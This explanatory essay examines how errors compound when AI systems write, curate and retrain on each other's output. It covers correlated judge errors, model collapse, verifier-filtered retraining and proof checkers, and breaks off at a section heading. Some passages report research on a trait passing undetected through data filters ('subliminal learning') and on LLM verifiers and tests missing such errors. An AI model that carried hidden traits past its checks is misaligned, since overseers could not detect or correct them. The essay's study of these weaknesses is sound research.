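# Can external signals correct the loop between AI-written content and AI curation before errors compound?

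## How the loop works and what can correct it

Large language models learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use those patterns to produce new text. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used these models to write articles, product pages, summaries and research papers. Other AI systems, often of the same kind, now rank and filter that writing, quote it in answers and train on it. One system's output becomes another's input, so a mistake that gets past the filter can reappear later and seem to confirm itself.

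Errors spread as systems copy them, and information from outside the loop (a person who checks, a measurement, a proof that fails) removes some of them. Errors compound if copying spreads them faster than this information removes them, and stay at some tolerable level if removal is faster.

### One claim on its way round

Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* (2026), describes a hypothetical chain. A technology website tests a gadget by hand and publishes a review. An AI system summarises the review, a second website turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third rewrites the guide, perhaps with additions from a chatbot. When a shopper asks an AI assistant about the gadget, the assistant searches the web and finds several pages that appear to agree, though all of them are based on the same test.

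Suppose the reviewer measured nine hours of battery life with the screen dimmed, but the summary leaves out that condition. The buying guide then lists nine hours without qualification. The assistant finds the number on three pages and repeats it with three citations. Someone pastes that answer into a new comparison page, which becomes a fourth source for the next assistant. The error spreads without anyone lying, and all four pages depend on one person's test of the gadget.

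The generator is the AI system that produces text in such a loop. The curator is the system that ranks, filters, cites or selects text, which determines what people see or what the next system learns from. In one cycle, a generator produces content, a curator selects some of it, and the next producer reads it or trains on it. The shopping assistant is both curator and generator, since it picks pages and then writes from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, meaning the model answers from documents it fetches at that moment. A cycle through a search assistant can finish in a day, while one through training, where model output serves as synthetic data for a new model, can take many months.

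An external signal is information about whether content is right that comes from neither the generator nor the curator. For the battery claim, it could be a second tester's timing of the gadget, or a buyer's finding that the screen goes dark after six hours. A verifier accepts or rejects items of generated content, and may be a person, a program or another model. Not every verifier provides an external signal. If a model reads the three pages and finds them consistent, its verdict adds no information about how long the battery lasts.

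External signals also cost money, and the loop may weaken the businesses that pay for them. Kumari cites a Reuters Institute finding that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 websites fell 33 per cent in the year to November 2025, which makes hands-on testing harder to fund while rewriting gets cheaper. Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, raises the same worry in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). He says the models draw their strength from what people wrote without them, and asks where that knowledge will come from if people stop producing it.

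### Three kinds of drift

Drift is the movement of content away from the truth or from its original variety over many cycles. Drift toward false claims, like the nine-hour battery, is the most obvious kind, but content can also lose variety while every page stays accurate.

Rare content can vanish by chance. Say one review in a hundred mentions that the gadget's hinge creaks in cold weather, and a new guide draws on fifty reviews picked at random. The chance that none of the fifty mentions the hinge is about 60 per cent. Once the detail is gone from the pages that later systems read, nothing inside the loop can restore it. (In training, the same process contributes to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety in models that train repeatedly on model output.)

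Unlike chance loss, systematic bias pushes the same way in every cycle. A summariser that softens criticism slightly will turn a mixed review into a favourable one after enough rounds, even if each version is a fair paraphrase of the last. A fact-checker can test a false claim on its own, but detecting bias or lost variety requires comparing a whole collection of text with an outside reference.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew monthly samples of new websites from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran an AI-text detector over the samples and compared the AI share with measures of similarity, positive sentiment and factual error. Websites that the detector flagged as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than the rest, and their average score for positive sentiment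 was about twice as high. The researchers found no significant rise in factual errors. The correlation with the AI share was slightly negative (−0.19), and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

So the measurable drift up to mid-2025 was towards sameness and cheerfulness. The result on accuracy deserves some weight, but a modest increase in errors could easily go undetected in 33 monthly data points, and an average over random pages doesn't show which claims later systems repeat.

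### How much of the web is machine-written

The best-known estimates seem to contradict each other. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of the pages in their July 2026 sample. Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies gain search traffic, estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI writes half of new articles.

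Pew and Graphite both drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Pew team took 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, about 490,000 pages in all. Graphite took 55,400 pages, limited to articles with a publication date, and averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
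| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, old and new, with meaningful signs of AI writing or editing | July 2026 snapshot | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, among pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 snapshot | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | First half of 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, primarily AI-generated | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

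Most of the gap comes from Pew's inclusion of old pages, which ChatGPT could not have written. Once the Pew team left them out, its figure more than tripled, to 35 per cent. The remaining gap, from 35 to 50 per cent, has at least two plausible causes. Graphite counted only articles and list-style pieces, which companies publish in bulk to attract visitors, while the Pew sample includes every type of page. Pew's figure also covers everything since late 2022, including early months when few people used these tools, whereas Graphite's describes one recent quarter. The cut-offs work in the opposite direction, raising Pew's figure relative to Graphite's. Pew Research Center's methodology page gives a cut-off of 0.2 on a detector scale from 0 to 1, so lightly edited pages count, while Graphite mostly required AI text to make up the larger part of an article.

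Detector error is too small to matter much here. Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably almost all false alarms. Graphite measured false-alarm rates of 1.4 to 1.8 per cent on 15,700 older articles, and average miss rates of 2 per cent or less on articles it generated with three recent models. It did not test AI drafts that a person had reworked, and if detectors often miss those, the true shares are higher.

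Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in Pew's samples carry a machine-readable date, and they are not a random subset, so the 35 per cent figure applies only to dated pages. The agreement between Pew and Dolezal and colleagues also rests partly on their use of detectors from the same company, Pangram, though Graphite's other two detectors show a similar trend.

Growth in the AI share of new articles has also slowed. By Graphite's count, the share reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 per cent within two, and has stayed near half since early 2025. These figures don't measure how much machine-written text re-enters the loop, which depends on what curators select. Graphite reports from a separate study that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. In early 2026 the Pew team found AI text on about 9 per cent of .com pages but only about 1 per cent of .edu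 and .gov pages, so a curator that relies on university and government sites will encounter much less of it.

### Why a second AI system is a weak outside check

Having one AI system check another is a cheap way to screen this much text. The value of the check depends on independence, meaning how unrelated the two systems' mistakes are. If a generator gets 10 per cent of claims wrong and an independent checker misses 10 per cent of those errors, 1 per cent of claims end up wrong and approved. If the checker instead makes the same mistakes as the generator, it approves all of the errors and the figure stays at 10 per cent.

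*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. The study used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public Stanford leaderboard, and compared each pair of models only on questions both got wrong. The pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

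Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as expected given their common training data and design. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer.

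One could object that random picking is too low a bar, since some wrong answers tempt everyone, people included. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, goes some way to meeting this. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate (whether the first implies the second, for instance), and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 human annotators. A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

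effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine judges (k) and an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors (r), the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected for independent judges. Differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the shortfall. Panels of people were worth four to six independent votes on the same kind of material, roughly double this panel's figure, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Some of the disputed items have no clear right answer, so "wrong" sometimes means that the judges chose a minority reading.

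The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The experiment does not identify the cause. Adding small open models to a panel of leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate (93.3 against 91.5 per cent).

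A majority vote among models can miss the right answer even when some of them have it. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

An AI curator may also favour machine-written text for its style. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text, or text like it, over equally good text from others. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had each model write new summary paragraphs for 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools were common. The model then chose between its own paragraph and the human one for the same candidate. After controlling statistically for writing quality, the study found that the larger models had a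 bias of 67 to 82 percentage points towards their own version. At 82 points, a model picks its own text about 91 times in 100. In simulated hiring rounds, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

It is less clear that a model favours its own text in particular. Xu and colleagues found weaker and inconsistent effects when a model compared its own text with text from other models, and GPT-4o leaned towards DeepSeek-V3's summaries. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a judge votes for its own inferior answer with how often it votes for another model's inferior answer to the same question, and found that the two rates were close. On average, 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments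 came from the judge's general uncertainty on questions it could not answer well.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a compatible result by re-analysing an experiment in which five models wrote product descriptions and the same five chose between those and human ones. Every model picked GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time; people picked them 36 per cent of the time. Across products, film summaries and research abstracts, the extra preference for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, which the data cannot distinguish from zero. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares the interest. The calculation uses public data.)

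A preference for machine-style text that all the models share is a bigger problem for the loop than a preference each model has only for its own output. Pairing a curator with a different company's generator would remove much of the bias towards its own output, but the shared preference would remain. These experiments mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these biases may have changed.

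### A small model of errors and corrections

Simple arithmetic helps show what an external signal has to achieve. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for the real web.

Let "error" be the share of content that is wrong at the start of a cycle. During the cycle, copying multiplies existing errors by a growth factor g, and generators add new errors b. The external signal then removes a fraction c of the total, the correction share. What remains is

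next error = (1 − c) × (g × error + b)

Each existing error therefore leaves (1 − c) × g errors after one cycle. The total settles if that product is below 1 and keeps rising if it is 1 or more. This means errors stay bounded only if c exceeds 1 − 1/g.

If g = 1.2, so that errors grow by a fifth in each cycle, and b = 1 per cent, the threshold is 16.7 per cent. A signal that removes 30 per cent of errors per cycle exceeds this threshold, and the error share settles at about 4.4 per cent. It never reaches zero because generators keep adding mistakes. A signal that removes 10 per cent falls short, and existing errors double about every nine cycles. The two signals might look similar over a month, since both find and remove real mistakes.

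Whether errors compound depends largely on g, which none of the web studies above measures. When error is measured as a share of all content, copying alone does not push g above 1. If wrong and right pages multiply equally fast, the share stays the same and g equals 1. For g to exceed 1, errors must spread faster than sound content, for example because curators favour machine-written pages and those pages contain more mistakes. At g = 1, any steady correction keeps errors bounded, although a 10 per cent correction share would still leave 9 per cent of content wrong. Dolezal and colleagues found no measurable fall in accuracy, which is consistent with either a g close to 1 or a higher g with effective correction.

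The damage also depends on delay, the number of cycles between an error's appearance and its correction. With g = 1.2, an error left uncorrected for 12 cycles multiplies by 8.9. Correction then requires finding and removing 89 per cent of the copies just to return to the initial number. Correcting only the original page would have little effect.

The formula also assumes that the signal catches every kind of error equally well, but real signals cannot detect some kinds of error, however often someone applies them. For those errors, c is zero. Suppose the signal cannot detect a tenth of new errors and removes 30 per cent of the rest. The detectable errors level off at just under 4 per cent. The undetectable ones start from almost nothing, reach the same level after 12 cycles and pass 18 per cent after 20. The formula fails as shares approach 100 per cent, because little correct content is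 left to displace. Anyone who tracked quality with the same signal would see only the detectable errors, so the system would look stable and healthy.

### Four questions for any correction

The arithmetic turns into four questions that one can put to any proposed check, whether in medicine, web search or mathematics.

The signal's independence is a matter of degree, given the evidence on shared mistakes. A second model from another company provides some independence, but much less than a fully independent check would. Human reviewers also lose independence if they consult the same assistant before deciding. A correction share measured on easy or familiar errors will overstate how well the signal corrects errors it shares with the generator.

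A signal can be fully independent of the loop and still detect only a very narrow range of errors. Timing the battery with a stopwatch settles the battery claim, but it can't show that the hinge complaint has disappeared or that a mixed review has gradually turned into praise. Detecting those errors requires a comparison with the original set of reviews.

How late a correction comes depends on how many cycles the loop completes first, so calendar time can mislead. A correction that takes a month may be prompt for a model that its developer retrains once a year, but far too slow for a search assistant that picks up new pages daily.

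People who detect an error often can't remove it. A buyer whose gadget died after six hours can post a complaint, which may be the only other first-hand measurement of its battery life. But the complaint changes nothing in the loop until someone edits the pages that list nine hours or a curator stops selecting them.

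## Models retrained on their own filtered output

A developer who trains a model on an earlier model's output controls nearly every part of the loop, including which text goes in, who or what checks it, and how much human writing stays in the mix. The long training cycles also leave time for checking. Nobody has that much control over the open web, so if external signals can correct any loop before errors compound, they should be able to correct this one.

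### Replacing real data or adding to it

Concern about this loop grew in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" in *Nature*. They trained a series of models, each on the unfiltered output of the one before. According to the 2026 paper *Context Collapse*, rare events in the original data vanished, the models' behaviour narrowed and the defects were irreversible.

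The result depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse no longer occurred when they added each new batch of model output to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

Suppose a model learns the average of some quantity from one batch of real measurements. Call the expected squared error of its estimate 1. The model then generates a new batch of the same size, scattered around its estimate, and the next model learns from that batch.

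If each new batch replaces the old one, every round adds 1 to the squared error, which reaches 11 after ten rounds. If the new batch joins the old ones, it makes up only half of the second model's data, a third of the third model's, and so on. The effect of its random error shrinks in proportion, so the rounds add 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, with each addition smaller than the last. The squared error is about 1.56 after ten rounds and never passes 1.65, even though real measurements make up less than 1 per cent of the data by the hundredth round.

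The error never drops below 1 either. Keeping the old data limits how much new error each round can add, but it doesn't remove existing error.

Whether such a model has "collapsed" depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without bound, which doesn't happen here. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts any long-run error above that of the starting model, so a rise from 1 to 1.56 qualifies. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. Eleven batches of real measurements would have cut the squared error to 0.09, so the accumulating model does badly by that standard.

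A model can stop improving while its error stays bounded, which helps reconcile results that otherwise look contradictory. *Context Collapse* reports a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt a model's progress in generalising. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating data can add so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained on the real data alone.

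Later theory, summarised in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), adds that stability depends on how good the first model was, what proportion of real data the developer retains and how the training set grows. Even accumulation needs some mathematical regularity to work. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on mixes of fresh real samples and the current model's output. With 10 per cent fresh samples per round, the output gradually dispersed, while with 90 per cent it stayed stable. Those runs rebuilt the training set every round, so they did not have the stabilising effect of accumulated data.

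### Chance loss and selection

Rare material can also disappear by chance, as the hinge complaint could. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) calculates this loss exactly for n-gram models, simple programs that choose the next word by looking up which words have followed the last few. In the paper's loop, a model learns from the public text record and adds a batch of new text to it, and the next model learns from the updated record.

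If a word has frequency p and the new batch contains M words, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is

(1 − p)^M

If a word appears on average once in a thousand words (p = 0.001), the chance that a batch of 1,000 words doesn't contain it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, even though the expected number of appearances is one. With a batch of 5,000 words, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

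A rare word's expected frequency stays the same from one round to the next, because batches that leave it out are balanced on average by batches that use it two or three times. If each batch replaces the whole record, however, a lost word cannot return, because a plain n-gram model gives zero probability to a word absent from its training text. The same mathematics describes genetic drift, in which rare gene variants die out by chance in small populations. If new text replaces only half of the record, the variance in the word's frequency per round falls to a quarter, and the remaining half may still contain the word.

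A model retrained on its own output usually loses phrases before it loses individual words. If it needs the two previous words to reproduce a phrase, it loses that context first and then relies on fewer preceding words. Its text remains fluent but becomes more generic. Riis illustrates this with a three-word model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, run for ten generations of 120,000 tokens (roughly words) each. A filter that favoured text the model could easily continue preserved more of the three-word patterns but also made the writing more repetitive.

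Selection can change the outcome, depending on what it rewards. Riis's programs can look several words ahead, which lets them produce patterns longer than their memory normally allows. If they publish whatever they generate, which he calls descriptive publication, the published record settles into a state where a program with only the short memory would write the same text. Under normative publication, which rewards quality, correctness or novelty, the longer patterns survive.

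Riis measures the difference as the gap, in bits, between the record and what a short-memory program would write after learning from it. In matched runs of 40 generations, the gap fell to practically zero under descriptive publication and settled above zero under normative publication. (Riis's caption puts the final gap at 2.57 bits, while a title on the plot gives 0.109. Either figure fits the theorem, which requires only that the gap be positive and no larger than 4.64 bits in this set-up.)

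AI curators that prefer machine-style text are closer to the descriptive case, since they reward text that resembles what is already there. The normative case requires someone to supply a standard. Code and mathematical proofs can have an explicit test, but in ordinary prose, as Riis notes, a filter may just reinforce existing editorial and social preferences. The theorem also does not establish whether the standard is right. A rule that rewarded elaborate but false arguments would keep them in circulation.

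It is uncertain how far these results apply to large language models, and Riis doesn't claim that such models behave like n-grams. He connects the two by showing that any model trained to predict the next word moves towards the word patterns of the published record, as far as its design allows. So if the record narrows in general, later models should narrow too. But a large model, unlike a plain n-gram model, can produce phrases that weren't in its training data, and it may lose rare material more slowly than the formula implies. The proof for normative publication also covers only rules that score text on a gradual scale, not the accept-or-reject filters that developers often use.

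### Filtering pulls a model towards its verifier

Yi and colleagues study a cycle in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items.

The simplest version again has a model that estimates an average. The model generates values scattered around its current estimate, and the verifier accepts only those inside a range assumed to contain the true average. The average of the accepted values becomes the new estimate. If the old estimate was below the middle of the range, the filter removes more low values than high ones, so the new estimate is closer to the middle.

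Retraining on filtered output can improve a model that started from little real data. Such a model is likely to be wrong in a direction that depends on which examples it happened to see. Statisticians call that scatter variance. Filtering reduces variance because it draws models with different starting errors towards the same point. If that point isn't the truth, filtering also adds bias, an error that always goes in the same direction. A single round improves the model if the variance it removes outweighs the bias it adds.

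As retraining is repeated, the verifier's influence grows and the original data's influence fades. Yi and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship, the model converges to the centre of the verifier's range of plausible values. Convergence is exact only if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. If the number is fixed, the model keeps fluctuating around that centre.

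Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's range is centred on 11, and the model's estimate starts at 7 and halves its distance to 11 each round.

| Round | Model's value | Distance from verifier's centre | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Many | near 11 | near 0 | near 1 |

It is best to stop after round 2, but the verifier's decisions don't show this. The distance to the verifier's centre keeps shrinking and the verifier accepts a growing share of the output, so by the verifier's measure the model improves in every round. Only an independent measurement of the true value would show that the error has started to rise.

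The final error of 1 is still much smaller than the initial error of 3. But if a model started at 9.5, with an error of only 0.5, the same process would eventually double the error. Filtering reduces error in the long run when the verifier is more accurate than the model it checks.

A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster but to the same value, which is 11 in the one-dimensional example. Once the model is close to that value, a filter that accepts values within about 1.4 standard deviations of its centre roughly halves the remaining distance each round. Narrowing the range to one standard deviation cuts the distance to under a third each round.

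A verifier that rejects errors in only one direction causes worse problems. Yi and colleagues show that if it rejects values that are too high but accepts every low value, the estimate never settles and eventually falls without limit. A text filter that removed harsh wording but never excessive praise would have the same flaw.

Even an unbiased verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) assumes a verifier that measures every error exactly and accepts answers whose error is below a chosen threshold. When retraining updates the whole model, a tight enough threshold shrinks the error from the original model by a roughly constant factor each round. When retraining updates only some of the parameters, as methods that use less compute do, tightening the threshold first lowers the error and then raises it, partly because too few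 samples pass.

A verifier can also only choose from answers the model generates. If those answers vary little compared with the model's error, the accepted ones come mostly from cases the model already handled well, and retraining on them improves it little. Sheen and Zhou find that adding a moderate amount of randomness therefore improves the result, although too much makes it worse.

### Digits and news summaries

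Yi and colleagues also tried filtering on real data. In one experiment they trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. In every round, a second network scored new images for realism, and the generator retrained on the top 10 per cent for each digit.

FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered run reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated severely.

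The verifier in the successful runs had trained on all 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator started with. The generator therefore benefited indirectly from this real data through the verifier's choices. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones progress stopped early or reversed. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering did not improve FID, but it still prevented the collapse that occurred without it.

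Yi and colleagues also tracked a loss that reflects how well the generator accounts for real digits it hasn't seen. This loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, as the worked example predicts. It ended at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. FID kept improving, so it didn't reveal the decline. The verifier favored realistic images and tended to reject kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly, so the images became sharper while the fit to real handwriting worsened.

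The text experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Yi and colleagues first trained it on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the reference versions. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. In a parallel run without the filter, they hovered around their starting point. (The researchers report these scores only as curves.)

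The filter in this experiment had a reference summary for every article, which developers who use synthetic data because they lack real examples usually won't have. The unfiltered model also didn't improve over 15 rounds of retraining, but it didn't get clearly worse, so retraining without a filter didn't lead to collapse here.

### A trait that passes through the filter

These filters check only the visible content of each item. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data with no visible trace of it, an effect they named subliminal learning (a version appeared in *Nature* in 2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers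 in the right format, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picks the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

The filter cannot detect the trait because the trait is carried in the statistical pattern of the numbers, which depends on the teacher model's internal state. The filter already removes every word, so running it again removes nothing more.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared the same underlying model or behaved very similarly. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on context. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a default instruction that told the model its name. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that instruction in place, but in only 12.9 per cent without it, close to the 8.9 per cent of an untrained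 model.

The training method also matters. The experiments on open models used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. When Nief and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared, and they call it a fragile artefact of LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. There is also some evidence that the trait can pass between models of different designs when the data are ordinary language instead of numbers. So the known conditions for the effect may be incomplete.

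The effect of a loop depends on whether a trait grows or fades over many rounds. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations. They trained the original teachers on text about owls and every later model only on numbers generated by its predecessor, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same base model. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 per cent in the teachers to 55.6 per cent in their first students and 21.1 per cent in the tenth generation. Without any of this training, the base model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts.

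After the first step, the trait lost about a tenth of its strength per generation, a growth factor of roughly 0.9. An error with a growth factor below 1 fades even if no signal detects it, but this trait was still far from gone after ten rounds. The figures come from three chains, and the researchers picked two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable number sequences, so a typical chain might behave differently.

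The tenth-generation models also show how a test can miss a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instruction, none of 180 answers mentioned an owl, but measurements inside the models still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every question. A developer couldn't easily repeat that check, because it requires having access to the original teachers and knowing which trait to look for.

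The main danger is that a trait grows stronger with each cycle of retraining. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models various personas and beliefs and repeatedly trained successors on their output. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly faded or held steady, and in the rare cases where they grew, the text generally became less coherent. Traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own outputs, but this growth disappeared when they started each cycle from a fresh model. Restarting works even if nobody knows which trait to look for, so it is a useful defence against traits that have gone unnoticed.

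### How much real data a loop needs

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. In their model the training set keeps growing, and each synthetic example comes with a fixed number of new human ones. One of their requirements is

ratio × frequency of the rarest outcome > largest training error

In other words, new human examples of the rarest outcome have to arrive faster than training mistakes can wipe it out. If the rarest outcome has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and the training error can reach 0.0005, the ratio must exceed 0.5, or one human example for every two synthetic ones. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

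The theorem's full guarantee requires far more human data, over two million human examples per synthetic one for the same outcome and standard sampling settings. Under the scaling that Marchi and colleagues suggest, doubling the number of possible outcomes makes the required ratio nearly six times as high.

No developer could meet such a ratio, and nothing suggests that one has to. The theorem gives a sufficient amount, which can be far more than is needed. Under those standard settings, the equation behind the theorem implies that any positive ratio pulls the model back towards the human distribution. The remaining error is at most the training error divided by the ratio, so the simple requirement above is a better guide to whether rare outcomes survive.

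The other results don't give a universal percentage of real data either. Ten per cent fresh data was too little for diffusion models that discarded their old data, but a model that keeps all its data can have bounded error even as the real share shrinks towards zero. Sheen and Zhou's condition for checking is also relative, because the acceptance threshold has to be small compared with the randomness in the generated answers while still letting enough answers pass. In Yi and colleagues' result, more checking by a biased verifier only brings the model closer to the verifier's mistakes.

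*SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, points out that the known remedies require control of the loop, knowledge of the generator, or labels for the data. A developer who collects web pages of unknown origin may have none of these.

It is unclear how often collapse happens in practice. None of the studies above documents it in a commercial model, although Marchi and colleagues describe training on synthetic data as routine. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse typically appears within a few generations when fresh real data run short. If developers had retrained on raw output alone, they would probably have encountered it by now. Yi and colleagues give a plausible reason why they haven't, which is that practitioners rarely use synthetic data without first screening it with grammar checkers, human reviewers or other language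 models.

That is only modest evidence that the loop is under control, because companies disclose little about their training, and a model slowly taking on a verifier's bias wouldn't look like collapse. The risk is greatest where the verifier is another language model. Language models often make the same mistakes, so retraining a model on what the verifier approves would tend to reinforce the errors they share, even as the verifier gave the model higher scores.

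## Proofs and programs checked by fixed rules

A language model that serves as a verifier can share the generator's mistakes. A proof checker avoids this because it is a program that applies a fixed list of logical rules. Training the generator can't change those rules, and confident writing doesn't affect the verdict. Software test suites offer nearly the same protection by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

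### How a proof checker works

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) traces the idea of machine proof to the Logic Theorist, a 1956 AI program that could prove 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Much of the recent AI work in mathematics uses Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof can still contain gaps marked with the keyword "sorry" or axioms its author added, so a serious check also confirms that it has neither.

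Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of an error that Lean would catch. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

A faulty written proof relies on factoring the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. At x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but this factorisation gives −1, so they aren't equal. In Lean the author would have to prove them equal, and that step would fail. The correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), passes, and the result follows easily because a square is never negative and x + 1 isn't negative in this range.

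This level of detail takes a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to Paul Erdős's problem about points at unit distance, which took 1.2 million lines in Lean. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library, so the formal version had to include a proof of it from scratch.

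### A training cycle with a checker

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 theorems stated in Lean and no proofs. A model writes 16 attempts at each, Lean checks all 16,000, and the developer trains the model only on the accepted ones. The model then tries again. If each attempt at a theorem has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. If training on similar proofs raises the 5 per cent to 15, the chance of at least one success rises to 93 per cent, and the model has more correct proofs to learn from in the next round. A theorem with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt would be proved in 16 attempts less than 2 per cent of the time, and Lean can't improve those odds because it only checks the proofs the model writes.

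Lean rejects invalid proofs before the next model trains, so the correction share for them in this cycle is close to 100 per cent and there is no delay. These errors can't compound, whatever the growth factor.

Checking only the final answer is weaker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes STaR, an early self-training method in which a model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems. If the model can't solve a problem, it is given the correct answer and writes a plausible explanation that leads to it. That explanation then becomes training data, even though only its final answer is known to be correct.

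A loop can have an external signal without human examples. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets coding tasks and solves them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code in Python shows whether the answer is right. The model can choose easy or pointless tasks, but it can't change what the code does when it runs.

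### Training on the model's own majority vote

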